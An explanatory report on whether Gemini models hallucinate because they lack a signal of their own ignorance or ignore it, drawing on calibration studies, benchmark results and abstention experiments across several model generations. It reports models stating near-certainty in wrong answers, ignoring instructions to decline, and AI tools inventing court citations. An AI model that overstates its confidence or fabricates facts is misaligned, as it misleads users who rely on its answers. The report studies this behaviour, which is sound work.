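|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | As high for wrong answers as for right ones | Lower for wrong answers, though perhaps too high overall |
| The same question asked again | Wrong answers recur as steadily as right ones | Wrong answers change more often than right ones |
| Stronger instructions to decline | No change, or more declining of right and wrong answers alike | No change, or more declining of mostly wrong answers |

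A model that ignores instructions to decline therefore fits both explanations. A researcher can learn more by deciding which answers to withhold, based on the model's stated confidence or its repeated answers, and then counting how many of the withheld answers were right. If the signal is missing, the withheld answers will be right as often as the rest.

A model can also have a signal for some of its errors but not others, as research on earlier models suggested. According to the review in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), older models gave well-calibrated scores on multiple-choice questions and could learn to predict whether they would know an answer. But models mostly overstated their confidence when researchers asked them to put it into words.

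### Ranking answers and being calibrated

A model can be well calibrated and still be unable to pick out its own errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that assigns 99% confidence to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one is badly overconfident, but discarding the answers marked 95% would remove all its errors.

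The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

*The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) uses a related score, which depends on whether a model's confidence rises and falls with correctness. On one of the 24 confidence questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that the New York City subway has 472 stations, with a confidence of 10 out of 10, and the grader accepted the answer. A model that reported a 10 on every question would score about 50 out of 100, however many answers it got right.

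How well a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones determines how many right answers it must withhold to avoid errors. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of questions wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5%, it has to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85 it still has to withhold about 28%, and the share falls below 5% only at 0.95 or more. Published AUROCs for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85, although none of the figures the team highlights is for a Gemini 2.5 or Gemini 3 model.

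### Gemini's stated confidence

The largest test of Gemini's stated confidence is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and nearly 1,000 contributors describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Each model gave an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The calibration error is roughly the typical gap, in percentage points, between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. A model that always claimed 100% would have a calibration error equal to the share of questions it got wrong.

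| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 78 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (probable) | 37.5% | 57 | 62 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |

The middle row comes from the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page. It is probably Gemini 3 Pro, because its accuracy matches the 37.5% Google reported for that model at launch. If so, the newer model's calibration error was smaller because it got more questions right, which does not show better judgement. Both Gemini models had about nine-tenths of the error they would have had if they had claimed to be certain of every answer. GPT-5 was only slightly more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro but much less overconfident. The lowest error on the leaderboard is 20, for a model with an accuracy of 46.5%.

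This is a harsh test of confidence, because contributors could submit only questions that leading models had failed. It also tests memory less than SimpleQA does, since 41% of the questions are mathematics. The calibration error does not show how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured ranking for the cheaper Flash models in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* They gave each model 128 questions from Humanity's Last Exam at each of several penalties for a wrong answer. At penalties of 10 points or more, Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89%, while its calibration figures imply that it was right about 39% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 85% and about 12%.

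The team then removed each model's least confident answers step by step and averaged the accuracy of the remaining answers across the steps. If confidence ranked the answers randomly, this average would equal the model's overall accuracy. The table compares each published average with the averages calculated from the model's implied accuracy for random and perfect ranking.

| Model | Random ranking | Actual | Perfect ranking |
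|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39% | 53% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12% | 17% | 38% |

Both models' confidence gave some indication of which answers were right, but much less than it could have. The exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain because there were only 128 questions.

Gemini's confidence also hardly changed with the difficulty of the test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3 Flash was right about 88% of the time, and its stated confidence averaged 94%. Its accuracy was almost 50 points higher than on Humanity's Last Exam, but its confidence was only 5 or 6 points higher. It looked well calibrated on GPQA Diamond mainly because it got most of the questions right.

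The best ranking result for a Gemini model comes from questions about tables supplied with the prompt. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash had an AUROC of 0.812 and was the only one of five models whose stated confidence did substantially better than chance. Its average confidence was 88.9%, compared with 95% to 99% for the others. But a model can check an answer against a table in the prompt, which it cannot do when recalling facts from memory.

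Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* that Gemini 2.5 Pro had about the same calibration error on SimpleQA, a test of facts recalled from memory, as a model with only 4 billion weights. They had trained the small model on mathematics, with a reward that was highest when its stated confidence matched its chance of being right. The small model knew far fewer of the answers, so Gemini's greater knowledge apparently gave it no advantage in calibration. The comparison may favor the small model, because a model that knows few answers can achieve a low calibration error by stating low confidence nearly every time.

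Wu and colleagues also tested whether confidence could identify doubtful steps in solutions to hard mathematics problems. Flagging the steps a model was unsure of improved the ratio of right to wrong among the remaining steps by about 20% for the small model and 2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, assuming the paper's logarithms are natural. They had trained the small model on mathematics, but a 2% improvement still means that Gemini's confidence barely separated right steps from wrong ones.

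### When Gemini 3 Pro answered twice

The most direct evidence on the Pro model comes from a consistency check by Kalai and colleagues, which withheld an answer if the model's second attempt disagreed with it. On SimpleQA, Gemini 3 Pro's second answer differed from its first in roughly 14% of cases where the first was right and 68% of cases where it was wrong.

Only about a third of the withheld answers were right, compared with about 71% of answers in the whole test. Without the signal, the two shares would have been about the same. The check's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones, was about 0.77, in the middle of the range that Yona and colleagues report for other models. That was enough to cut Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate on this test from about 97% to 23%.

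The model gave the same wrong answer both times on about 9 of every 100 questions. Some of these answers may not have been errors, since Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions were faulty, and a model that has learned the true answer will repeat it. Others may be falsehoods that the model learned from its training text and would also repeat. Asking a question again does not help detect the real errors among these repeated answers.

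The check is also limited in practice because it needs a second answer to compare with the first, which a model that answers only once doesn't have. Yona and colleagues think a model could learn to report this kind of uncertainty anyway. Unlike the truth of an answer, which depends on the outside world, a model's tendency to contradict itself depends only on its own weights. A model could therefore learn to express doubt about answers it might change, even if it could never detect the errors it makes consistently.

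### Penalties and instructions had little effect

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a wrong answer would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points and that they could decline to answer. The questions came from tests of school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. Whatever the penalty, the models typically declined less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro was no more responsive to the penalty than the others. Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that the models are able to decline, but that training has made answering a habit.

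The lack of a signal about which answers were wrong cannot explain this behaviour by itself. A model that is right 90% of the time and loses 100 points for each error would lose about 9 points per question on average if it answered everything. Without that signal, its best choice would be to decline every question. So the models were not adjusting their answering threshold to the penalty, whether or not they had the signal.

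Wang and colleagues found the same insensitivity in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. They also tried a stronger prompt that told the models to use their confidence to decide and to abstain if it was too low, but this changed almost nothing.

The team then used an outside rule, instead of the models' own decisions, to withhold every answer whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. At penalties of 10 or more, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's average score from −0.52 to −0.17 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from −0.78 to −0.46, on a scale where declining everything scores zero. Wang and colleagues take such gains as evidence that models have useful confidence signals but fail to act on them.

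Most of the gain, however, came from declining more often rather than from declining the right questions. The rule withheld about 60% of Gemini 3 Flash's answers. Withholding the same share at random would have raised its score to about −0.21, nearly as high as the rule did. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, random withholding would have given a score of about −0.48. The Flash models' stated confidence would therefore have been a weak guide to which of these questions to decline, even if they had used it.

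The way a prompt offers the option to decline could matter. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews studies, mostly of other developers' models, in which the wording changed abstention more than the size of the penalty did. It also cites a separate study in which large models declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but did not follow it closely. GPT-4o, for example, declined 47% of the questions at a threshold of only 10%. So if Gemini ignores one prompt, that is weak evidence about what other prompts might achieve.

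A cleaner test would give a model the same questions twice, once with and once without the option to decline. There is no such result for Gemini here, but *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports one for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model. When Gemma had to choose one of four answers, it was right 55.1% of the time, and the probabilities it gave to the options separated its right answers from its wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.81. When it could also abstain, it answered 41.6% of the questions correctly and 31.2% incorrectly, and abstained on 27.2%.

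Gemma abstained more when its confidence was low. The odds of abstaining were about 43% lower at a confidence of 0.8 than at 0.7. But abstaining removed 13.5 points of right answers and 13.7 points of wrong ones, so accuracy among the questions it answered rose only from 55% to 57%. A good internal signal can evidently have little effect on results if the model itself decides when to abstain. Gemini may behave differently, and multiple-choice questions are easier to rank than questions with no options.

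### Facts stored but not recalled

So far, "does not know" has meant that a model fails to produce the right answer. A study by Google Research and the Technion, a university in Israel, tested whether a model had never stored a fact or had stored it but could not recall it when asked (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*).

The team took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. To test whether a model had stored this fact, the team gave it the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and asked it to continue. In a second test, they gave the model similar text followed by a question about the bassist's name. Both tests recreate the context in which the fact probably first appeared in the model's training data.

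To test recall, the team removed the article and asked four questions. They asked for the bassist once in formal wording and once in conversational wording, then did the same for the band. The models answered every question eight times, with and without thinking (working through intermediate text before answering).

For each question $q$, the grade $g(q)$ is the number of correct replies divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones. A model has stored a fact if $g(q) > 0.5$ on at least one storage test. It knows the fact if $g(q) > 0.5$ on all four questions. The storage tests never allow thinking, because a model might then work out an answer it had not stored. Each fact ends up in one of five groups:

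- not stored and not known
- stored, but not known even with thinking
- stored and known without thinking
- stored, but known only with thinking
- not stored, but known with thinking, perhaps by inference or a good guess

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without thinking and 11% or 12% with thinking. Thinking helped models built for it recover 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly, but at most about 20% of the facts they had not stored. This suggests that thinking mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored.

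Obscure facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-read fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-read fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-read pages but only 63.3% of those from the least-read pages. Thinking added 11.3 percentage points for the popular facts and 20.1 for the obscure ones.

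The definition of recall is strict. A model fails to recall a fact if it misses any one of the four questions, so it would answer an ordinary question correctly more often than these results suggest. The definition of storage is more lenient, because passing either test is enough and the surrounding article might help a model guess. The team tried to exclude guessable facts, and its findings were similar with cut-offs other than 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and graded the replies, but GPT-5 agreed with its grades 98.2% of the time. A bigger limitation is that all the facts come from Wikipedia, and Gemini may have stored far fewer of the professional facts in AA-Omniscience.

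A summary of *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026) lists Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models that had stored nearly all the facts on this test. This casts some doubt on the popular guess that Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly because it was larger and had stored more facts. Better recall may explain much of the gain on SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric, which rely heavily on Wikipedia.

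Failed recall could also explain some of the guessing. If a model has stored nothing about Love and Money, the unfamiliar name might be a sign that it does not know the answer. If it has stored the article but cannot recall Paterson's name, almost everything in the question is familiar, and the names of other members, such as the guitarist James Grant, are plausible answers. A signal based on familiarity would then favour answering even though recall has failed. This is an inference, because Calderon and colleagues did not measure confidence and their prompts asked only for an answer.

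People who cannot recall a word they know often sense that it is on the tip of their tongue. Calderon and colleagues make this comparison but do not claim that models work the same way. They found that models could often recognise an answer they could not produce. Questions that asked for the band were harder than questions that asked for the bassist when the model had to supply the name, but not when it chose from four options. A model might therefore use stored facts to reject a wrong answer, but only if the right one also came up as a candidate.

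Thinking for longer has a fair chance of recovering a fact that is stored but usually cannot recover one that was never stored, so declining is not always the best response. A model with good knowledge-awareness would have to tell these cases apart and choose between answering, thinking for longer and declining.

### Longer reasoning did not make Gemini 3 Pro decline more

On AA-Omniscience, longer reasoning raised both Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy and its hallucination rate. Wrong answers fell from about 45% of all questions on the low reasoning setting to 40% on the high one, but replies that were partly correct or declined also fell, from about 8% to 4%. The model was therefore no more likely to say when it did not know an answer. Reasoning did make the original Gemini 2.5 Flash more likely to say so, but not the updated version, so the effect seems to depend on how Google trained each model.

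*Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that recalling related facts while reasoning helps a model reach the right one, but that final answers are less often correct when the model invents some of those facts. An invented fact could also make a wrong answer look well supported, though the paper's result is about accuracy, not confidence.

Reasoning seems to help when the evidence is in front of the model. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) tested ten models on audio-visual questions in which some of the evidence conflicted. Gemini 2.5's pattern of declining to answer was the closest to people's, although it still answered too often when the conflicts were severe. Step-by-step reasoning improved the pattern for eight of the ten models, including Gemini. A contradiction in the input is probably easier to detect than a gap in memory, so this result may not carry over to closed-book questions.

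None of these experiments compares Gemini's stated confidence with and without reasoning, so they cannot show whether longer reasoning raised its stated confidence in wrong answers. For other models, Yona and colleagues cite some studies in which reasoning increased hallucination and made models less likely to abstain, and others in which reasoning models expressed their confidence more accurately.

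Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for the signal directly. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, trained to detect errors in mathematics. The probe worked almost equally well with thinking on and off, even though thinking cut the model's share of correct final answers on unaltered problems from 29.1% to 12.8%. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on Gemini because Google does not release its weights. Yona and colleagues point out that such probes often fail on subjects they were not trained on.

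### Which explanation fits better

For most of Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers on SimpleQA, the better explanation is that the model had a signal that it did not know the answer but did not use it. About two-thirds of the wrong answers changed when the model answered again, and withholding the inconsistent answers removed far more wrong ones than right ones. The signal was strong enough for the model to decline more questions, yet it answered 99% of them. Its lack of response to penalties also supports this explanation, because even a model with no signal should decline more often as the penalty for errors rises.

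The evidence for a missing signal is stronger when the model has to report its own confidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported near-certainty on questions it mostly got wrong, and using the Flash models' reported confidence to decide which answers to withhold worked only a little better than choosing at random. The model may have little access, within a single reply, to the uncertainty that shows up across repeated answers. If so, telling Gemini to be more careful would achieve little, but training it to recognise uncertain answers might still work.

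Yona and colleagues lean towards the explanation that models lack the signal, and argue that recent models have gained more from storing facts than from recognising the limits of what they store. They point to results on SimpleQA Verified, where models either answered nearly everything or lost many right answers by declining to answer, and none combined high accuracy with few errors. But each model appears there at only one setting, so the lack of such a model could reflect where developers set the threshold for answering as well as a limit on what models can detect.

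The two readings are closer than they seem, because Yona and colleagues argue only that models cannot separate right from wrong answers perfectly. An AUROC of about 0.77 is high enough for abstention to be useful, but far below the 0.95 that would let a model abstain with almost no loss of right answers. Gemini 3 Pro could have avoided most of its wrong answers on SimpleQA, but it would have lost about one right answer for every two wrong ones it avoided. It is less certain that the same holds for AA-Omniscience, since nobody has published repeated answers from Gemini 3 Pro on those questions. Later Gemini models that declined far more often provide a partial check.

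## What happened when later Gemini models declined more often

In February 2026, three months after Gemini 3 Pro, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which recalled about as many facts but guessed far less often. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) reported that its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 50%, compared with 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, and that its Omniscience Index was 17 points higher, which puts it at about 30. In the autumn, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had hallucination rates of 4% and 11% on a revised version of the test.

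### Gemini 3.1 Pro withheld mostly wrong answers

Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy was 53% at launch, close to its predecessor's. In the March 2026 list from Artificial Analysis, which the table uses, Gemini 3 Pro had 56% and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 55%.

| Out of 100 questions | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 56 | 55 |
| Wrong | 40 | 22.5 |
| Declined or partly correct | 4 | 22.5 |

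Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 17 or 18 fewer wrong answers than the older model and about one fewer right answer. If both models could recall the same facts, only about one in 18 of the answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro withheld would have been right. That would be impressive, but the totals cannot confirm the assumption. Accuracy would also have stayed about the same if Gemini 3.1 Pro could recall many new facts but declined to give them as answers.

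Gemini 3.1 Pro probably did not decline questions at random. It was right on about 71% of the questions it answered, so if it had declined at random, about 13 of the 18 withheld answers would have been right too. It would then have scored about 68% if made to answer everything, 12 points more than Gemini 3 Pro. An improvement of that size should show up on other tests of recall, and it doesn't. On SimpleQA Verified, Google reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, which answered nearly every question on such tests, and Epoch AI measured 74% for Gemini 3.1 Pro when it told the model to guess. The two models also have the same knowledge cutoff, January 2025.

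The two SimpleQA Verified scores come from different testers using different prompts, so the two-point difference could be noise. If it was real and carried over to AA-Omniscience, Gemini 3.1 Pro withheld about one right answer in every six, which is still much better than chance.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also compares well with asking Gemini 3 Pro each question twice and withholding answers that changed. If that check had worked as well on AA-Omniscience as it did on SimpleQA, it would have removed about 27 wrong answers and about 8 right ones per 100 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro removed fewer wrong answers, but it seems to have lost only one to three right ones, and it answered each question only once.

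This supports the view that Gemini 3 Pro had some signal about which of its answers were doubtful but did not use it. The evidence is not conclusive, because Google may have both improved the signal during training and trained the model to act on it. Still, by February 2026 a Gemini model with roughly the same knowledge could identify a large share of its own errors.

It still missed many. When Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an answer on AA-Omniscience, that answer was wrong about 29% of the time.

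### It declined when testers invited it to

Gemini 3.1 Pro declined much less often on SimpleQA Verified. In Epoch AI's earlier runs, which gave the model only the question, it declined 2% of the time. Its later score of 74% suggests that it did not answer about a quarter of the questions correctly. If that was also true in the earlier runs, it gave wrong answers to more than 90% of those questions. By this measure, it was about as prone to guess as earlier Gemini models.

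Only the AA-Omniscience prompt invited models to admit ignorance. The questions also differ, and Gemini may be better at detecting that it lacks an obscure engineering fact than that it has the wrong year for an award. But Gemini 3 Pro was given the same instruction and mostly did not follow it. So Google may have trained the newer model to decline when the prompt invites it to, without otherwise changing its behavior.

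If so, someone who types a plain question into a chat window might see little of the improvement, while a developer could get most of it by adding a sentence to the prompt. The Gemini 4 results presumably have the same limitation, since they come from the same test.

### Gemini 4 Argon on the original questions

Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected users at the end of September 2026, before Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience, so it can be compared with the earlier models on the old questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon had an accuracy of 50%, a hallucination rate of 15% and an index of 42. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an accuracy of 63%, a hallucination rate of 51% and an index of 43.

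Argon's accuracy was 5 points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The August change of grader should not distort this comparison much, because Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the results of all models at the time. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was still about 50%, Argon gave 15 fewer wrong answers and 5 fewer right answers per 100 questions.

In the first step, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about one right answer for every 17 or 18 wrong ones it avoided, while in the second, Argon lost one for every three. We would expect this from a model that can only imperfectly predict which of its answers will be wrong. It can start by declining questions it would almost certainly get wrong, but after that it has to decline questions it has a reasonable chance of getting right, like those in the 60% band of the earlier three-band example.

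The ratio of one to three probably makes Argon look better than it should. It is based on the assumption that Argon knew no more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Argon belongs to a newer generation and may well have known more. Any extra facts that it knew but withheld would be additional correct answers lost by declining, and they would not show up in its accuracy.

Argon's caution almost certainly raised its index overall, even if it declined some questions that it should have answered. It declined or only partly answered about 42 of every 100 questions. This would have lowered its index only if more than half of the withheld answers would have been right. In that case, Argon could have scored over 71% by answering everything, well above GPT-6 Astra's 63%. That is possible, but there is no other sign that Argon knew that much.

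### A revised test gave Argon a much lower rate

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1. Artificial Analysis says the new set has 3,000 questions, half as many as before. The company removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models, as well as the 600 it had published in 2025. It also added new questions and corrected faulty ones.

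Each of these changes can move a score even if the model stays the same. Removing easy questions lowers accuracy, corrections can raise it, and new questions could raise or lower it. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that models scored 2 points lower on the index on average, but the median drop was only 0.6, so a few models must have lost far more than the rest.

Argon's index rose instead, from 42 to 46. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) shows that its accuracy slipped from 50% to 48%, while its hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4%. Its wrong answers per 100 questions therefore fell from 7 or 8 to about 2. Part of the difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50% hallucination rate and Argon's 4% came from the change of test rather than from an improvement by Google.

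Faulty questions might explain some of the fall. They matter most for a model that makes few errors, because they make up a larger share of its wrong answers. If 5 of every 100 old questions had a wrong reference answer and Argon had given the true one, correcting them would have removed about two-thirds of Argon's wrong answers. If GPT-6 Astra had also given the true answers, the same correction would have lowered its rate from 51% to about 43%, but its rate on version 1.1 was 50%. So faulty questions can't explain the whole fall unless the new questions happened to be ones on which Astra guessed more often.

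Argon itself may have changed. Google added it to the developer interface on 13 October, between the two sets of results, and could have adjusted it before then. Artificial Analysis has not explained the difference. The safest comparison uses the original questions, on which the rate was about 90% for Gemini 3 Pro, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15% for Argon.

Argon probably did not do well by memorising test questions, because it did better after Artificial Analysis had removed the public ones. The company has since published a new public subset. On its results page, the public and private scores of 86 models correlate at 0.991, with an average difference of 0.2 points. Close agreement was expected, because the company chose the public questions to match the private ones, but it means that outsiders can rerun the test on the public questions and get a fair estimate of the full result.

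### Carbon answered more questions

Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google announced four weeks after Argon, declined to answer less often. On its high reasoning setting, its accuracy on version 1.1 was 58%, 10 points above Argon's, and its hallucination rate was 11%. Its index of 54 was the highest of any model at the time.

Carbon gave 10 more right answers and 2 or 3 more wrong ones per 100 questions than Argon, so about four in five of its extra answers were right. Carbon may have known more, or Argon may have declined questions it could usually have answered. The published totals fit both explanations, and the truth is probably a mixture of the two. To separate them, a tester would have to make both models answer every question.

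Yona and colleagues observed that no model on SimpleQA Verified combined high accuracy with few errors. Carbon came much closer on AA-Omniscience. Its accuracy was 10 points below the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and it answered fewer than 5% of all questions wrongly. The tests differ, so this result doesn't directly refute the earlier observation, but it suggests that the apparent limit on models' self-knowledge came partly from where developers had set the threshold for answering.

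*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives a much lower figure for Carbon than the 11% from Artificial Analysis itself. It calls 4.2% the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The figure might come from a lower reasoning setting, in which case Carbon would resemble Gemini 3 Pro, for which longer thinking raised both accuracy and the hallucination rate. It might also be Argon's rate under the wrong name, since Argon had a rate of 4% and an accuracy of 48%. The article's details need some caution because it describes Carbon as unreleased, although Google had already made it generally available.

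Google has since released another large model, Gemini 4 Neon. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) attributes Neon's one-point gain over Carbon on the Intelligence Index to small improvements in knowledge work, visual reasoning and coding, which is not evidence of a further change in how often Gemini declines to answer.

### What the missing right answers are worth

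Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 46 on version 1.1, but Argon gave 20 fewer right answers and 20 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model on the test, at 68%. Its score implies that it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, which makes its hallucination rate roughly 69%.

The index rates these as equally good, but the ranking changes if the penalty is larger or smaller than one point. The table shows the scores calculated from the published figures.

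| Points lost per wrong answer | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 58 | 68 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 42 | 44 | 2 |
| 9 | 29 | 16 | −130 |

Claude Fable 5.1 is the best choice for someone brainstorming for a pub quiz, who will check every answer and so loses little from a wrong one. Carbon is the best of the three over a wide middle range of penalties for wrong answers. Argon overtakes it only when the penalty for a wrong answer reaches about four times the credit for a right one.

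Some wrong answers do that much harm. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations that AI had made up, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, a court ordered sanctions of more than $110,000 against lawyers who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. A lawyer who gets "I don't know" loses only the time it takes to look the case up. These court cases involve AI tools in general, so they don't show how often any Gemini model invents a citation.

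A model that often says it doesn't know may annoy people, and the index doesn't measure this. On version 1.1, Argon gave no full answer to about 50 of every 100 questions, and Carbon to about 37. The questions are specialised, so everyday use should produce far fewer refusals. Still, people may stop using a model that often doesn't answer, or switch to one that always does, even when it's wrong.

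The lower hallucination rate also helped Google in the rankings. When Carbon took first place on the Intelligence Index, it scored 59, one point more than Claude Opus 5.5. The non-hallucination rate makes up 5% of that index. Carbon's was 89% and Claude Opus 5.5's was 50%, a difference worth about 2 points. Claude Opus 5.5's higher accuracy made up about 0.7 points of that. Without its low hallucination rate, Carbon would probably not have come first. Kalai and colleagues had argued that developers would take abstention seriously only if the main leaderboards rewarded it. The Intelligence Index did reward it, but it is unclear whether Google had that reward in mind.

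### Google has not explained the change

*Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that Google disclosed few details about Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that its model card refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro. The article describes reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning, problem solving and theorem proving, but lists the training methods as undisclosed. None of these subjects is obviously related to declining to answer.

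Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about a page on model training, in a chapter on safety and security measures. That leaves little room to explain in detail how Argon learned to decline.

The test results make it less likely that Gemini 3.1 Pro declined more often because Google had it answer each question twice behind the scenes and suppress answers that disagreed. That would have required far more text, but Gemini 3.1 Pro used only about 2% more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than Gemini 3 Pro to complete all the tests in the Intelligence Index, and its price per token stayed the same. AA-Omniscience is only one of those tests, so the total could partly hide a large increase there. Even so, the figures make a change to the model's weights through training more likely than extra work at the time of answering.

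The obvious ways to make a model decline more often are to use a training reward that penalises wrong answers and to train it on examples of declining, but Google may have used something else. Gemini 3.1 Pro came only three months after Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests that the change did not need a new generation of models.

### Does memory matter if a model can search?

One could object that Gemini 3 Pro's good memory and bad guesses matter little in practice, because most chatbots can look up facts they do not remember.

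The objection is partly right, because search makes stored facts less valuable. But search also makes it more valuable for a model to identify which questions it can't answer from memory, since a reply of "I don't know" can prompt a search, while a wrong answer gives no sign that one is needed.

We can use the results on the original questions to estimate roughly how much this could change the ranking. We assume that every question a model declined or only partly answered goes to a search tool, and that the search leads to the right answer 80% of the time.

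| Model | Right from memory | Passed to search | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 73 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 18 | 77 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 42 | 84 |

Argon recalls the fewest facts from memory of the four models but has the best final result. Gemini 3 Pro gains almost nothing from search because it rarely declines a question. The 80% success rate for search is made up, but Argon stays ahead of second-placed GPT-6 Astra as long as search succeeds a little more than half the time. The real rate could conceivably be lower than that, since declined questions tend to be about obscure facts that may be hard to find online.

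A developer could avoid the problem by making the model search every time. If searches succeeded at the same rate, every model in the table would then get 80 questions right, including Gemini 3 Pro. This is a viable option for a company that does not trust its model's judgement, but it requires 100 searches where Argon needs 42. It also replaces some right answers from memory with wrong ones from a bad search.

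Models still make errors with search switched on. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.8% on FACTS Search, so it did not correctly answer about one question in six. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that this error rate was 55% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, which implies that the older model scored about 64%. On FACTS Parametric, without search, the reduction was 35%. The two tests use different questions, so the scores do not show how much search itself helped. But the larger reduction on FACTS Search suggests that Google improved Gemini's use of search more than its memory.

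When the search results do not contain the answer, a model can still either admit that it doesn't know or guess. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 83.8% doesn't show which it did on the remaining questions. A guess made after a search may be harder to spot than one from memory if the user assumes that the model checked its answer against the search results.
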